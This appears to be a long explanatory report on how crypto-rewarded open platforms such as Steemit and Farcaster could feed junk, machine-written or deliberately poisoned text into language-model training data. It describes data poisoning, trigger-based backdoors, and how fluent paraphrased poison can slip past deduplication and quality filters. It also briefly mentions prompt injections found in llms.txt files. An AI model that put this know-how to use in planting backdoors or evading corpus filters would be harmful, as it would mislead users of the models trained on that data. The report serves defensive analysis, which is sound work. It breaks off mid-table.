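# Poisoning and quality risks when models train on open platforms that pay for posts

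## Open platforms that pay for posts, and how training data is made

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, learn by predicting text, most of it from the public web. Some platforms, a small part of the web, pay their users in cryptocurrency to post and to vote on other people's posts. Many of these platforms are permissionless, meaning anyone can open an account, post and copy the data without an operator's approval.

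Training on text from an open platform that pays for posts could harm a model in several ways. Someone might plant passages to change the model's behaviour. Users might post junk because it earns money, or generate posts with a chatbot, so that new models are trained on the output of older ones. How likely these harms are depends on how the platforms work and what happens to posts between publication and training.

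### What a blockchain does

Most platforms that pay for posts use a blockchain, a list of records that many computers maintain together and no one can edit alone. Each computer, or node, can hold a copy of the list and check new entries independently.

Users sign each entry with a secret key, in effect a very long random number. The software combines the key with the message to produce a signature, a code that anyone can check against a matching public key. In an example from the documentation of Neynar, which acquired the social network Farcaster in January 2026, Alice writes "Hello @bob", signs the message and publishes it to one server, and it spreads to the other servers within seconds. The signature proves that Alice's key produced the message, but not who Alice is, whether she holds other keys, or whether she wrote the sentence herself.

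The history is hard to change because the nodes group entries into blocks, and every block contains a link to the one before it, usually a short fingerprint computed from the earlier block's contents. If someone alters an old entry, the fingerprint changes and no longer matches the link in the next block, so every other node can detect the change. Changing the history therefore requires the other operators' agreement. On the network that now carries Farcaster's posts, at least two-thirds of the validators (the computers that approve blocks) must sign off on each new block, according to Neynar. An immutable record, then, is one whose past entries nobody can alter or remove without the agreement of those who run the network, though the term is slightly too strong because operators sometimes do agree.

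### Payment, pseudonyms, copying and permanence

For someone choosing training text, four properties of a platform matter more than the technology it uses. Payment for posts or votes gives people a motive to write that is unrelated to informing readers. Pseudonymous accounts let one person pose as many people, using what are called Sybil accounts. Anyone can copy the posts, so a company can train on them without asking permission, and an attacker can count on them being available to that company. Posts are also permanent, so a bad one remains available after people have recognised it as bad.

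These properties do not always travel together.

| Platform | Pays for posts or votes | Accounts | Copying | Permanence of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steemit | Yes, both | Pseudonymous | Open to all | High: posts sit on a blockchain |
| Hive | Yes, both | Pseudonymous | Open to all | High: posts sit on a blockchain |
| Farcaster | Yes, through several separate schemes | Pseudonymous, small fee | Open to all | Limited: the network drops old and deleted posts |
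| Lens | Unclear | Pseudonymous | Open for public posts | Varies: developers can allow deletion |
| Bluesky | No | Pseudonymous, free | Open to all | Limited: users can delete |

Steemit, which launched in 2016, has all four. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Crypto Logic* describes it as looking like the forum site Reddit with a price tag on every post. The site pays in crypto tokens, which are tradable units of its own currency. Votes are stake-weighted, so a vote counts for more when the voter holds more of that currency.

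Hive exists because many of Steemit's users lost a fight over who controlled it. The investor Justin Sun bought the company in December 2019, along with 20 percent of the Steem tokens in circulation. Users pushed for a rule change to keep him from immediately gaining dominant influence. Sun then persuaded several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote with the millions of Steem tokens they held, and won. Many longtime users left for Hive, a new blockchain with the same design, and took their holdings with them. On Steem, currency holders elect the small group that produces the blocks, so "the agreement of those who run the network" could be secured with the votes of a handful of large holders.

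Farcaster, which resembles X and opened to the public in 2023, separates accounts from posts. According to its *Architecture* page, the blockchain handles account creation, storage rent and the keys for connected apps, while a separate network of servers called Snapchain handles posts, likes and follows. Snapchain resembles a blockchain in that it uses signed entries and linked blocks, and Neynar itself calls it "blockchain-like", but it can discard old data. Nodes may delete ordinary blocks after a week, which permanently removes deleted posts from the network, and an account that exceeds its storage allowance loses its oldest posts. Ordinary blockchains cannot easily discard old data because they move money and have to stop people from spending the same coin twice.

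Farcaster has no official currency either. In *Beyond Single-Tokenomics*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe a mixture of weekly payments from Farcaster in USDC (a crypto token pegged to the dollar), reward schemes run by outside developers, and tips between users. By April 2025, when their data end, the yearly storage fee for an account had fallen from $7 to $2. In November 2026 Quilcast, a small independent Farcaster app, told newcomers that they could register an account for about $0.20, with a recovery phrase generated in the browser as their only identification. At that price, registering a thousand Sybil accounts would cost about $200.

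Lens is harder to classify. Blockworks' *Lens launches mainnet today, bringing a potential new era to SocialFi* reported that Lens moved more than 12 million posts to its own blockchain, with a storage system that allows data to be either permanent or deleted. Lens therefore keeps more on a blockchain than Farcaster does, yet a post on Lens may be easier to remove than one on Steemit. It is unclear whether Lens pays for posts as such. Mask Network took over as its steward in January 2026, according to Jaupi's (2026) *Vitalik Backs Decentralized Social Media as Mask Network Takes Over Lens*.

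Bluesky is a useful contrast because it is open but does not pay for posts. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) recounts how it grew out of a research team inside Twitter. It runs on the AT Protocol, a published set of rules for exchanging data that other services can adopt, and its posts flow through a public stream. In August 2026, the AT Protocol team released a new version of its streaming service with a replay function. The team did not open an early test of non-public data until that same month. Planted text is as much a concern on Bluesky as on Farcaster, but junk written for rewards is much less of one.

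All five differ from the big commercial networks in who decides about training. Oshinowo and colleagues note that Instagram and LinkedIn train their own models on their users' data. Such a company can refuse outsiders access to that data and expel suspicious accounts before it trains. No one on an open network has comparable power to do either.

### From a post to a model

A model's pretraining corpus is the large body of text it first learns from. Developers assemble it in stages, and most stages remove some of the text.

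Training datasets usually begin with a crawl, in which a program follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation, publishes the best-known public crawl, with a new release almost every month. Its October 2026 release holds 2.16 billion pages, or 371.19 tebibytes of uncompressed content (a tebibyte is about 1.1 trillion bytes). New material gets in quickly. About 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages in the August release came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

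A second way to collect data from an open network is to copy it straight from a node. In *Behind Farcaster*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) found about 3,000 Farcaster servers in early 2025. At the time, each server was meant to hold everything on the platform, and anyone could set one up. The researchers ran two and collected 165 million posts and replies. Their whole record of Farcaster's social activity, including likes and follows, took up about 172 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Snapchain's design also provides for a daily snapshot file that anyone can download. These copies include account numbers, timestamps and reactions, which a crawler would have to reconstruct from the page.

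The copy may not be complete. Ye and colleagues counted 240.9 million posts and replies in March 2025, but a month later the same seven researchers found 165 million in their study of rewards, about 76 million fewer. Farcaster drops old posts, which may account for part of the gap.

The next step is text extraction, in which software removes menus, advertisements and page code and keeps the readable words. In compressed form, the raw page files in Common Crawl's August release take up 84.78 tebibytes and the extracted text takes up 5.84, or about 7 percent as much. Posts copied from a node need hardly any extraction because they are already text.

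Deduplication then removes repeats. Exact copies are easy to find because identical documents have identical fingerprints. To find near-copies, builders compare how many short word sequences two documents share and discard one document if the overlap is high. This matters on platforms where spam earns money, because deduplication may reduce a message pasted from a hundred accounts to one document but keep all hundred versions if a chatbot reworded each one.

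The remaining documents go through a quality filter, a rule or classifier that decides which ones enter the corpus. The rules tend to be crude, such as dropping a page that is too short or repeats the same line. A classifier is a small model, trained on examples of wanted and unwanted text, that scores each document. Builders don't have to make their own, because Common Crawl now distributes IBM's GneissWeb quality and category labels alongside its pages. Both kinds of filter assess the words on the page, generally without information about who wrote them or what the writer was paid. Separate experiments test how much planted text gets past all these stages.

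In pretraining, software splits the corpus into text tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads as single units. (These are unrelated to crypto tokens.) The model predicts each text token from those before it, and after every batch of predictions the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation a little more likely. The program makes this adjustment in the same way whether the text is true or false.

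Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data. Developers train the pretrained model further on chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, or on people's judgements of which of two replies is better. Platform text can enter at this stage too, because question-and-answer threads with votes closely resemble fine-tuning data. Each document has more influence in a small dataset than in a corpus of billions.

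### Poisoners, spammers and machines

People often say "poisoning" for any bad text in a corpus, and the word then covers three risks with different causes.

Data poisoning means placing text in training data on purpose to change how the resulting model behaves. The change may be general, such as describing some product less favourably, or it may be a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Researchers report the poison rate, which is the share of the training text that is poisoned. This rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts documents or text tokens, since one document can have ten text tokens and another ten thousand.

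Poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page for a working model to read, and which takes effect without a training run. Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files (files that websites publish for AI systems to read) from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few. Poisoning is harder to distinguish from marketing. Common Crawl's blog has urged businesses to make sure that their content gets into AI training data, and a firm that follows this advice meets a strict reading of the definition of poisoning, because it deliberately places text to change what models say. Most people would use the word only when the text deceives or the model's resulting behaviour does harm.

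Platforms that pay for posts can attract low-quality text even when nobody is trying to poison a model. After the social site Taringa! began sharing revenue with its authors in bitcoin, plagiarised content on the site rose by 30 percent, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. Text plagiarised for money contains no trigger and isn't written to push a model in a chosen direction, so any damage it does should depend mainly on its volume.

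Machine-written text is a separate worry because large amounts of it can do harm even when it is fluent, original in wording and accurate. One such harm is model collapse, the loss of accuracy and variety when developers train successive generations of models on the output of earlier ones. Payment attracts automated authors to these platforms. On Steemit, posting bots collect the same rewards as people, which discourages human authors, according to *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques* (2020). That paper predates ChatGPT, and bots' prose has improved since.

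One person can produce low-quality text, machine-written text and poisoning with the same posts. Suppose an operator runs a hundred accounts that post chatbot prose praising a new coin. If the aim is only to collect rewards, the posts are low-quality and machine-written but not poison. If the operator also hopes that future chatbots will recommend the coin, the same posts are poison too. The operator's intent doesn't change the posts' effect on a model trained on them, but it matters to a defender because the remedies differ. Deduplication helps against copied junk but does little against fresh paraphrase. A filter that favors good prose will remove a lot of spam but let a well-written poisoned document through.

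### The missing experiment

A search of arXiv, where most machine-learning research appears, found no study that trains a language model on posts from a platform that pays in cryptocurrency. The nearest match is the Steemit paper on posting bots, but its model only separates bots from people and does not generate text. Someone may well have trained a language model on such posts without studying the effect. *DLT-Corpus* (2026), a large collection of text about distributed ledgers (the family of technologies that includes blockchains), is the sort of dataset that could contain them, and commercial developers rarely publish a full list of their training data.

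So the cases for and against concern both rely on combining separate studies. Some researchers have measured how rewards affect posting, others have measured what filters let through, and others have damaged a model in the laboratory with text they wrote or picked themselves. Connecting these findings requires inference. Proof that rewards increase junk on Farcaster would not show how much of that junk reaches a training corpus, and an experiment that starts with poisoned documents already in the training set does not test whether a filter would have stopped them.

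## Steemit and its market in votes

Steemit is a good place to start studying the effects of payment because its blockchain, Steem, records both votes and payments. If an author pays a stranger who then votes for the author's post, anyone with a copy of the data can see both events. Researchers have used this record to study vote buying, in which authors pay other accounts to vote for their posts.

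### One coin, one vote

Steemit weights votes by stake to defend against Sybil accounts. If every account had one vote, a person with a thousand accounts would have a thousand votes. In its white paper, Steem (2017) therefore proposed counting coins instead of accounts. Someone who splits their STEEM, the platform's main crypto token, evenly among a thousand accounts gives each a thousandth of the influence.

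Only locked coins count towards voting. Holders lock STEEM by converting it into Steem Power, and converting it back takes thirteen weekly instalments. The idea was that people who can't sell quickly will vote for whatever makes the platform valuable in the long run.

The white paper also discusses the obvious weakness that people can vote for themselves. Steem creates new coins every year and pays out 75 percent of them to people who post, vote and comment. If all holders voted only for their own posts, nobody else would earn anything and the currency would fail to attract newcomers. But any one holder who did this would collect undeserved money with very little effect on the currency's value. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person gains by doing something that hurts everyone if they all do it.

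Steem had two checks on large holders. Users can cast downvotes, so many small holders can cancel out a large one. Large holders also have the most to lose if the currency falls, which should discourage them from abusing their votes. Still, the white paper argues that eliminating abuse "is not possible and shouldn't be the goal", because even abusers do some work and paying them still distributes the coins. That position is reasonable for people launching a currency, but less reassuring to anyone who wants to use the posts, since a post written to collect coins has served its purpose once its author is paid, whatever its quality.

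### How a vote becomes money

The exact rules were hard to find. Li and Palanisamy (2019), in *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms*, worked them out from the software's source code because, as far as they knew, Steemit had never formally published the details. In August 2018 the blockchain was putting about 53,800 STEEM a day into a pool for posts, or roughly $134,500 at the exchange rate they used. Each vote gives a post some "reward shares", which are its claim on that pool:

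reward shares = stake × (voting power × strength − 0.0049) ÷ 50

Stake is the voter's locked STEEM, which the software counts in units called VESTS, at about 2,000 VESTS per STEEM. Strength is a percentage from 0 to 100 that the voter chooses for each vote. Voting power starts at 100 percent, drops by about two points with every full-strength vote, and recovers by 20 points a day. A user can therefore cast about ten full-strength votes a day indefinitely, but voting more often makes each vote count for less.

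A post collects reward shares for seven days and then competes with other posts for a slice of the pool. The author gets 75 percent of the slice and the voters share the other 25 percent. Each voter's payment depends on timing:

payment = 0.25 × P × (√(B + v) − √B) ÷ √T × min(m ÷ 30, 1)

Here P is the post's total reward, B is the number of reward shares it had before this vote, v is the number this vote added, T is the final number of shares, and m is the number of minutes between publication and the vote. The square roots favour people who vote before others do. The last term reduces the reward for votes cast in the first half hour, and the forfeited amount goes to the author.

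Suppose Ana has 1,000,000 VESTS, worth about $1,250, and votes at full strength 15 minutes after a post appears. Her vote adds 19,902 reward shares. Ben has three times as much and votes an hour later, adding 59,706. Nobody else votes, and the post earns 40 STEEM, or $100, from the pool. The author's share is 30 STEEM, leaving 10 for the voters. The square root of Ana's 19,902 shares is exactly half the square root of the combined total, 79,608, so she and Ben are each entitled to 5 STEEM, although he contributed three times the weight. Because Ana voted halfway through the penalty period, she keeps only 2.5 STEEM. The other 2.5 goes to the author, who receives 32.5 in total.

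Now suppose Ana spreads her stake over a hundred accounts and votes with all of them. Each account holds 10,000 VESTS and adds 199.02 reward shares, for the same total of 19,902. Her payment as a voter also stays at 5 STEEM before the penalty, because the intermediate square roots cancel when the accounts vote one after another. The white paper was right that Sybil accounts add nothing to the weight of a person's votes, but they can still make one person look like a crowd in the comments.

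The timing rule also affected when votes arrived. Li and Palanisamy added up the voting weight that arrived in each second after publication and found two peaks, one at the sixth second and the other at second 1,803, just after the half-hour penalty ends. Six seconds is too short to read a blog post, and accounts with medium or large stakes contributed more to both peaks than the smallest accounts did. Much of the weight behind a Steemit post may therefore have come from people or programs guessing what others would vote for.

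### Renting out a stake

Because Steemit weights votes by coins, users can lend each other voting weight through an operation called delegation. The lender still owns the coins and can take the voting weight back at any time, but the borrower votes with it in the meantime. The stake in the formula is therefore the voter's own holding, minus anything lent out, plus anything borrowed. *SteemOps* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2021), a dataset that runs to the end of November 2019, contains 2.56 million delegation operations and 508.5 million votes.

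Lending stake has legitimate uses, but it also makes it possible to run a business selling votes. Suppose a seller has borrowed enough stake to direct $100 from the shared reward pool to any post. An author who buys that vote receives $75 of the $100, so the author profits at any price below $75. The seller collects the price plus up to $25 as a voter, and pays the lenders rent out of that total. Neither the author's profit nor the seller's depends on the quality of the post. Because the money comes from a shared pool, authors who don't buy votes earn less.

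The white paper's argument about large holders looks weakest here. Lenders keep their coins locked and lose money if the platform declines, but all holders share that loss, while the lender alone collects the rent. This is the same prisoner's dilemma as self-voting, except that the lender no longer has to write anything.

### Matching payments to votes

To find out how common vote buying was, Li and Palanisamy collected all 539 million operations that 1.12 million users made on the blockchain from its start in March 2016 to the end of August 2018. They looked for payments where the memo, a short note the sender can attach, contained only a link to a recent post by the sender. They then checked whether the recipient voted for that post within seven days of its publication.

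Of 18.2 million payments, 5.03 million (27.69 percent) had only a post link in the memo, and 2.94 million (16.17 percent of the total) were followed by a matching vote. The busiest recipient made 113,068 of these trades and earned nearly $1 million, or a little under $9 per trade. Most of the sellers who dealt with the thirty most active buyers advertised openly, with words such as "boost", "promote", "whale" or "upvote" in their account names.

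Li and Palanisamy found that most of the thirty highest-earning sellers borrowed their voting weight from several large holders and paid them regularly. The largest lender had earned more than $1.5 million this way, more than the busiest seller took in. According to the researchers, the same person also controlled the top-ranked witness, one of the elected accounts that produce Steem's blocks, so someone with great influence over the platform was profiting from a trade that undermined its rankings.

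The 16.17 percent figure is a share of payments, not of votes or posts. The 2.94 million matched votes over two and a half years are few compared with the more than 21 million votes that users cast in August 2018 alone. Bought votes probably carry much more weight than ordinary ones because of the borrowed stake behind them, but a count of payments does not measure how much of the reward pool those votes moved.

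The test also misses payments made in Bitcoin or in currencies designed for privacy, which Li and Palanisamy expected smarter sellers to switch to. It doesn't catch buyers who add a word to the memo, friends who trade votes without paying, or authors who rent stake directly and vote for their own posts. Some matches might be innocent, for instance if someone sends a tip with a link and the recipient likes the post. But few people would send a tip with a bare link to their own writing, so the figure is more likely to understate vote buying than overstate it. The figure is weaker as evidence of automation. Li and Palanisamy call the sellers suspected bots, and 113,068 trades would be a lot to do by hand, but the test only detects selling.

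### Could honest votes find the best posts?

Vote buying would matter less if Steemit's voting system were otherwise good at finding quality. Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues (2019) tested whether it is with a mathematical model in *A Puff of Steem*. In the model, each voter likes each post to some degree between 0 and 1, and a post's true quality is the sum of those numbers, with every voter counting equally. Voters look at the top few posts on a list and vote for the one they like most, and the software reorders the list by stake-weighted votes.

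They proved that once two voters have different stakes, the system can put the wrong post first even if everybody votes honestly. In a small example based on their proof, Rita has two coins and Paul has one. Rita rates post A at 1 and Paul rates it at 0, so its quality, the sum of their ratings, is 1. Rita rates post B at 0.25 and Paul rates it at 1, so its quality is 1.25. Weighted by stake, A scores 2 × 1 = 2 and B scores 2 × 0.25 + 1 = 1.5, so the worse post ranks first because the richer voter prefers it.

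When all voters have equal stakes, the model guarantees a correct order for lists of up to 70 posts. The limit is 70 because a full-strength vote takes about 2.4 hours to recharge, which allows 69 recharges in a seven-day window and so 70 votes at full power. On longer lists, some votes are cast below full power, and there is always some set of posts that the system will rank incorrectly. When Kiayias and colleagues simulated 300 honest voters and 100 posts, only the first three posts ended up in the right order.

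These standards are demanding, and a list can be useful without being in perfect order. The proofs also show only that bad cases exist, not how common they are. The simulation of dishonest voters is more worrying. It had 100 honest voters, 100 posts, and a group that voted only for one post, which nobody liked and which started at the bottom. Once the group had about fifty members, its post overtook all the others. Every voter in the simulation had the same stake, but on Steemit one account could borrow the weight of fifty, so a single purchase might have the same effect as the whole group.

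Actual payments were not closely tied to how informative a post was either. Thelwall (2017), in *Can Social News Websites Pay for Content and Curation?*, examined 925,092 first posts by new members. The average reward was $0.01, although one post earned $20,680.83. This average can't be an ordinary mean, because all the posts together would then have earned less than that one post. Longer and more positive posts with personal details earned the most, while informative or topical ones earned less. First posts are a special case because newcomers introduce themselves, but Thelwall found that later posts also tended to do better when they were more personal. Voters seem to have been welcoming people as much as judging their writing, which matters if votes are used to choose training text.

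The most direct evidence on whether vote buying makes the writing worse comes from Mishra's *Decentralized Blockchain Governance and Collusion*, which compared authors who bought votes on Steemit with those who did not. Buyers received $29 a week more in rewards. Prolific authors gained the most, while those who posted little might not have covered the cost of the votes. Buyers stayed on the platform longer but gradually contributed less. As more authors bought votes, the overall quality of contributions and the platform's market value both fell.

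This fits the idea that paid promotion crowds out good writing, but cause and effect are hard to separate. People who buy votes may have been more interested in money to begin with, which could explain part of the $29. Quality and market value might also have fallen together for another reason. Li and Palanisamy found that new registrations closely followed the price of STEEM, and a falling price could drive good authors away even if nobody sold votes.

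### Accounts that post from a template

Posting bots publish text that a crawler would collect, whereas vote sellers don't have to publish anything. In *Posting Bot Detection on Blockchain-based Social Media Platform using Machine Learning Techniques*, two people read the output of 984 Steemit accounts from February to December 2019 and classified 325 of them as bots. They disagreed on 41 accounts before discussing them. This share of about a third isn't an estimate for the whole platform, because the researchers included only accounts with at least 40 posts or replies.

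The annotators' main rule was to count an account as a bot if it wrote ten or more times in a row with the same wording, changing only details such as numbers, links or account names. One of their examples is a notice telling an author which account upvoted them and at what percentage. Other bots announced the winners of gambling games or published ranking tables. The annotators also classed as bots accounts that copied news and wrote few replies, and accounts that shuffled short sentences at random.

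The detection software looks for the same habit by listing the words that appear in many of an account's posts, then measuring how far each post's vocabulary is from that list. Posts made from a template stay close to the list and vary little. The researchers gave each method a score out of 100 that combines the share of flagged accounts that were bots with the share of bots that were flagged. With one type of classifier, the new measurements scored 83.8, against about 80 for measurements borrowed from earlier work on Facebook and Twitter. Using all the measurements together, including payment records, raised the score to 88.3. Bots also had smaller vocabularies than people and rarely followed other accounts.

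These scores are partly circular because repetition was central to both the labels and the measurements. They show that software can find template text, but an account that asks a chatbot for a new article every day would look quite different. In 2019, the researchers wrote that bots had already evolved towards more meaningful posts that made them look human, because downvotes took money away from obvious spammers.

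### Who used downvotes

Downvotes were Steem's main defence, but users had a financial reason not to cast them. In *Downvote Pool Deep Dive* (2019), Steemit's senior blockchain engineer, vandeberg, explained that a downvote used up the same voting power as an upvote and earned no reward. Anyone trying to make as much money as possible would therefore never cast one.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, studied downvotes cast from April 2016 to March 2020. About 46 percent of downvoters cast a single downvote, 83 percent cast no more than ten, and only 3.55 percent cast more than a hundred. The researchers counted accounts as suspected bots if their names were a word followed by a number, such as "cheetah01". By that measure, bots made up 2.6 percent of all downvoters but 14 percent of the most active ones. The test is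 crude because it misses bots with ordinary names and can count people who have a number in theirs.

Sun and colleagues also found that in about 9 percent of downvotes, the two users had downvoted each other, which they took as possible retaliation. There could be other reasons, such as each user thinking the other is overpaid. The figure could also understate the problem, since users who fear retaliation may not downvote at all, and the blockchain has no record of votes that were never cast. The researchers found no sign that users were targeting particular topics. They concluded that a small number of people may have abused downvotes but that large-scale abuse had not occurred.

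### The reform of August 2019

By 2019 Steemit had accepted that the rewards were not working as intended. *Improving the Economics of Steem* listed self-voting, spam and the lending of stake to vote-selling bots among the problems. An automated comment below it showed that a reader had just bought a 29.66 percent vote from a bot. Steemit proposed three changes, to be introduced together.

One change raised the voters' share of rewards from 25 to 50 percent. Before it, a token holder whose votes directed $100 in rewards could earn at most $25 by voting for someone else's good post, or the full $100 by voting for their own. Afterwards, voting for someone else's post could earn up to $50, so self-voting still paid better, but by less.

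Another change altered how votes turned into payouts. According to vandeberg's *Reward Curve Deep Dive*, Steem originally gave large holders extra influence for each coin, and later made payouts proportional to votes. The new curve paid less for the first votes on a post and then gradually became proportional. Steemit hoped this would make it unprofitable to scatter self-votes over many obscure posts. Anyone who concentrated them on a few posts instead would be easier to spot and downvote.

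The last change was a separate allowance for downvotes, so that users could cast a few each day without giving up any upvotes. vandeberg suggested making it 10 to 25 percent of the ordinary voting allowance. With a full-sized allowance, everyone could take away as much as they gave, and in the extreme case no post would earn anything. He also expected some people to use every free downvote for profit, because money taken from one post returns to the pool for all the others. The *EIP FAQ*, a guide to the proposal, predicted a modest increase in toxicity.

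All three changes took effect on 27 August 2019, according to Steemit's *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING*. *The Future*, an announcement to customers from the vote-selling service Smartsteem, said that the penalty period for early votes was also getting shorter. *Steem Hardfork 21* (2019), a user's guide to the upgrade, said that the daily pool for posts would also shrink by 10 percent to pay for a new community fund.

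| Rule | Before 27 August 2019 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Split between author and voters | 75% / 25% | 50% / 50% |
| Payout for a given number of votes | Proportional | Lower for posts that would have made under 20 STEEM, higher for those above |
| Downvotes | Always use up voting power | A few each day are free |
| Penalty for early votes | First 15 minutes | First 5 minutes |
| Daily pool for posts | Full size | 10% smaller |

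Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement*, compared behaviour shortly before and after the change. Bots cast significantly fewer upvotes and users sent them significantly fewer payments, but the lending of stake to bots did not change significantly. People also cast fewer upvotes, and the total number of posts and comments fell. Reciprocal downvoting increased, which suggests that some users were using their free downvotes to retaliate.

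Li and colleagues treat these as effects of the downvote allowance, and some of them probably are. The rise in reciprocal downvoting is hard to explain any other way. For the rest, the method can detect a change on a particular date but cannot separate the effects of several changes made on that date. The new split alone could have reduced payments to bots, because a bought vote that steered $100 to a post now brought its author $50 instead of $75. It could also have discouraged writing, since it cut the author's share of each payout by a third. The new curve further reduced payouts to people with small audiences. The reform as a whole therefore appears to have reduced vote buying and, to some extent, ordinary activity, but the evidence doesn't show that free downvotes would do the same on another platform.

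Large holders kept lending stake to the bots at a steady level while the bots' visible income was falling, which is a reason for caution about even the good news. The holders may have been slow to react, or the bots may have found other ways to earn. Smartsteem, for one, planned to stay in business and told customers it would raise its minimum purchase, a sensible response to a reward curve that paid less for posts with few votes.

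### Did bots put people off?

In *Impact of Bot Involvement in an Incentivized Blockchain-Based Online Social Media Platform*, Delkhosh, Gopal and colleagues (2023) tracked bots and people on Steemit over time. They found that human engagement rose with bot engagement, which makes the drop in human activity seem less surprising. The link weakened as a post gathered more votes. Changes in rewards significantly shifted the behaviour of both groups, and the researchers suggest that platforms could use bots to keep people active.

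This seems to contradict the common complaint that bots drive people away. Visibility may explain the pattern. Votes push a post up the rankings, where more people see it, and an extra bot vote makes little difference to a post already near the top. Alternatively, bots and people may have been drawn to the same posts. If the visibility explanation is right, a reform that removed bot votes should also reduce human votes, as happened after August 2019.

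Still, engagement is different from quality. This kind of study would count a bought vote as a success if it led fifty people to comment on an advertisement. Delkhosh and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that bots drove users off the platform, but their finding is compatible with Mishra's, because activity on a site can rise while the quality of its posts falls.

### Two copies of the same history

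Hive split from Steem in 2020, a few months after the reform. As a fork, it continued from a copy of the same blockchain, so it began with the reformed rules and all the old posts. For example, a website for browsing Hive's records includes Steemit's *Improving the Economics of Steem*, published the year before the split, and the original was still on a Steem website in 2026. A crawler can therefore collect posts from before the split at least twice, including those that vote sellers promoted.

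Much less is known about how the vote market has developed since then. Li and Palanisamy stopped collecting data in August 2018, the posting-bot sample ends in December 2019, and Sun and colleagues' downvote data end in March 2020. These figures all describe the single platform that existed before Steem and Hive split. Both are still readable in 2026, but the old percentages are a poor guide to how much of their newer text received paid votes.

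## What token rewards did to posting on Farcaster

Farcaster has neither the single official currency nor the shared pool of rewards, divided by votes, that gave rise to Steemit's vote market. Outside developers can pay its users in any crypto token and under any rules, so researchers can compare several reward schemes on one network. Yang and colleagues made this comparison using a copy of the platform from 27 April 2025, which held 894,678 valid accounts and 165 million posts and replies.

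### Three ways to get paid

Before passing a post on, a Farcaster server checks its signature and whether the author has paid the yearly storage fee. In the version that researchers measured, servers also compared their records every two hours to fill in gaps.

The servers' copies still differed. Ye and colleagues sent 28,116 test posts through 2,267 servers. On average, a server's posts reached 92 percent of the others within a day, but 1.4 percent of the posts reached none, so anyone who copies a dataset from one badly connected server will miss some text. The two servers that Yang and colleagues ran matched on more than 99.9 percent of records.

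The simplest reward is a tip, in which one user sends crypto tokens to another, directly or through a small app inside Farcaster. The study covers tips in USDC, which is pegged to the dollar, and in DEGEN, MOXIE, HIGHER and TN100X, four tokens that outside developers issued and whose prices move freely.

Developers also ran schemes that scored users and paid them automatically. In the DEGEN scheme, users nominated a post by replying with a message such as "100 $DEGEN", and authors could collect their earnings once a month. MOXIE paid daily under a published formula that added up a user's posts, replies and locked MOXIE. In February 2025, the company behind Farcaster began paying users $1 to $300 in USDC each week, using a secret formula based on engagement. The yearly storage fees fund these payments, according to Ye and colleagues.

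| Scheme | Period | Basis for payment | Recipients | Total paid | Median recipient's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEGEN | January to summer 2024 | Nominations by other users | 47,748 | $49.6 million | $111.03 |
| MOXIE | August 2024 to January 2025 | Published formula | 21,505 | $1.66 million | $1.95 |
| Official USDC | From February 2025 | Secret formula | 28,181 | $0.52 million | $1.00 |

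These totals run to April 2025 and value each payment at that day's price. The schemes and tips together reached 103,666 people, or 11.6 percent of all accounts and 17.6 percent of accounts that had ever posted.

The chance to make money seems to have drawn people to Farcaster. Sign-ups jumped when someone announced a DEGEN airdrop (a free distribution of crypto tokens) or launched a popular new coin, while three cuts to Farcaster's fee had little effect.

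### Posts that work as commands

Every DEGEN nomination was a reply, so the scheme filled the record with messages like "100 $DEGEN". Another service, Clanker, creates a new coin when a user tags it in a post with the coin's name and description. It had created 280,678 coins by 5 June 2025. A language model would learn little from either kind of message. Removing exact duplicates would catch identically worded nominations, but Clanker requests vary with the coin's name and description.

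Replies make up 78 percent of the messages in the April 2025 copy. The study doesn't report how many of them are nominations, thanks for tips or requests to bots, which anyone building a training set would need to know.

Two bot accounts sent 92.4 percent of the tips in HIGHER, giving users trivial amounts for replying to something or taking part in a lottery. Four out of five people who received HIGHER got less than five cents' worth in total. The bots were in effect paying people to interact, so a dataset that treated each HIGHER tip as one reader's approval would mostly be counting automated payments.

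### Comparing paid and unpaid users

Yang and colleagues paired each rewarded user with an unrewarded one who had a similar chance of receiving a reward. They estimated that chance from the age of the account, its past posts, replies, likes, reposts and follows, and any other rewards it had received. Active users are more likely to earn rewards, so without matching, a comparison of paid and unpaid users would mostly reflect how active they already were.

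Next they compared how each group changed between the four weeks before the first reward and the four weeks after. Suppose rewarded users went from three posts a week to five, while their matches went from three to four. One of the two extra posts would probably have appeared anyway, so the estimated effect of the reward is one post a week.

This only works if the two groups were following similar trends beforehand. If the rewarded users' activity was already growing faster, the money might not explain their later growth. The researchers tested for a gap in each of the four earlier weeks and allowed a gap in one of them, because people may post more while trying to qualify. They ran 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of activity and nine events (the eight rewards, plus linking a cryptocurrency wallet to an account). Sixty-three passed outright, six passed with a gap in one week, and 12 failed.

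Matching left out many recipients, especially in two of the schemes, which affects how to read the results. The researchers matched 15,100 of the 47,748 people in the DEGEN scheme and 7,217 of the 28,181 who received official payments. The most active recipients were probably the hardest to match, since few unpaid users resemble them.

The comparison also measures only the effect of receiving a payment, not the full effect of having a reward scheme. Unpaid Farcaster users knew about the rewards too, and some were presumably posting in the hope of earning one. If a scheme led both paid and unpaid users to post twice as much, the comparison would show no effect. It could therefore miss much of the extra text that rewards produce.

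Because people who post more usually receive more likes, Yang and colleagues also held a user's other activity constant, including activity after the reward. Their estimate for reposts is therefore closer to the difference between equally active users than to the total effect. That comparison is arguably more useful for judging quality, but holding constant something that the reward itself changed can distort the estimate. Rewards appeared to increase most kinds of activity before this adjustment, but afterwards the effects often shrank, and some reversed.

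### More posts, few extra likes, fewer reposts

| Reward | Posts written | Likes received | Reposts received |
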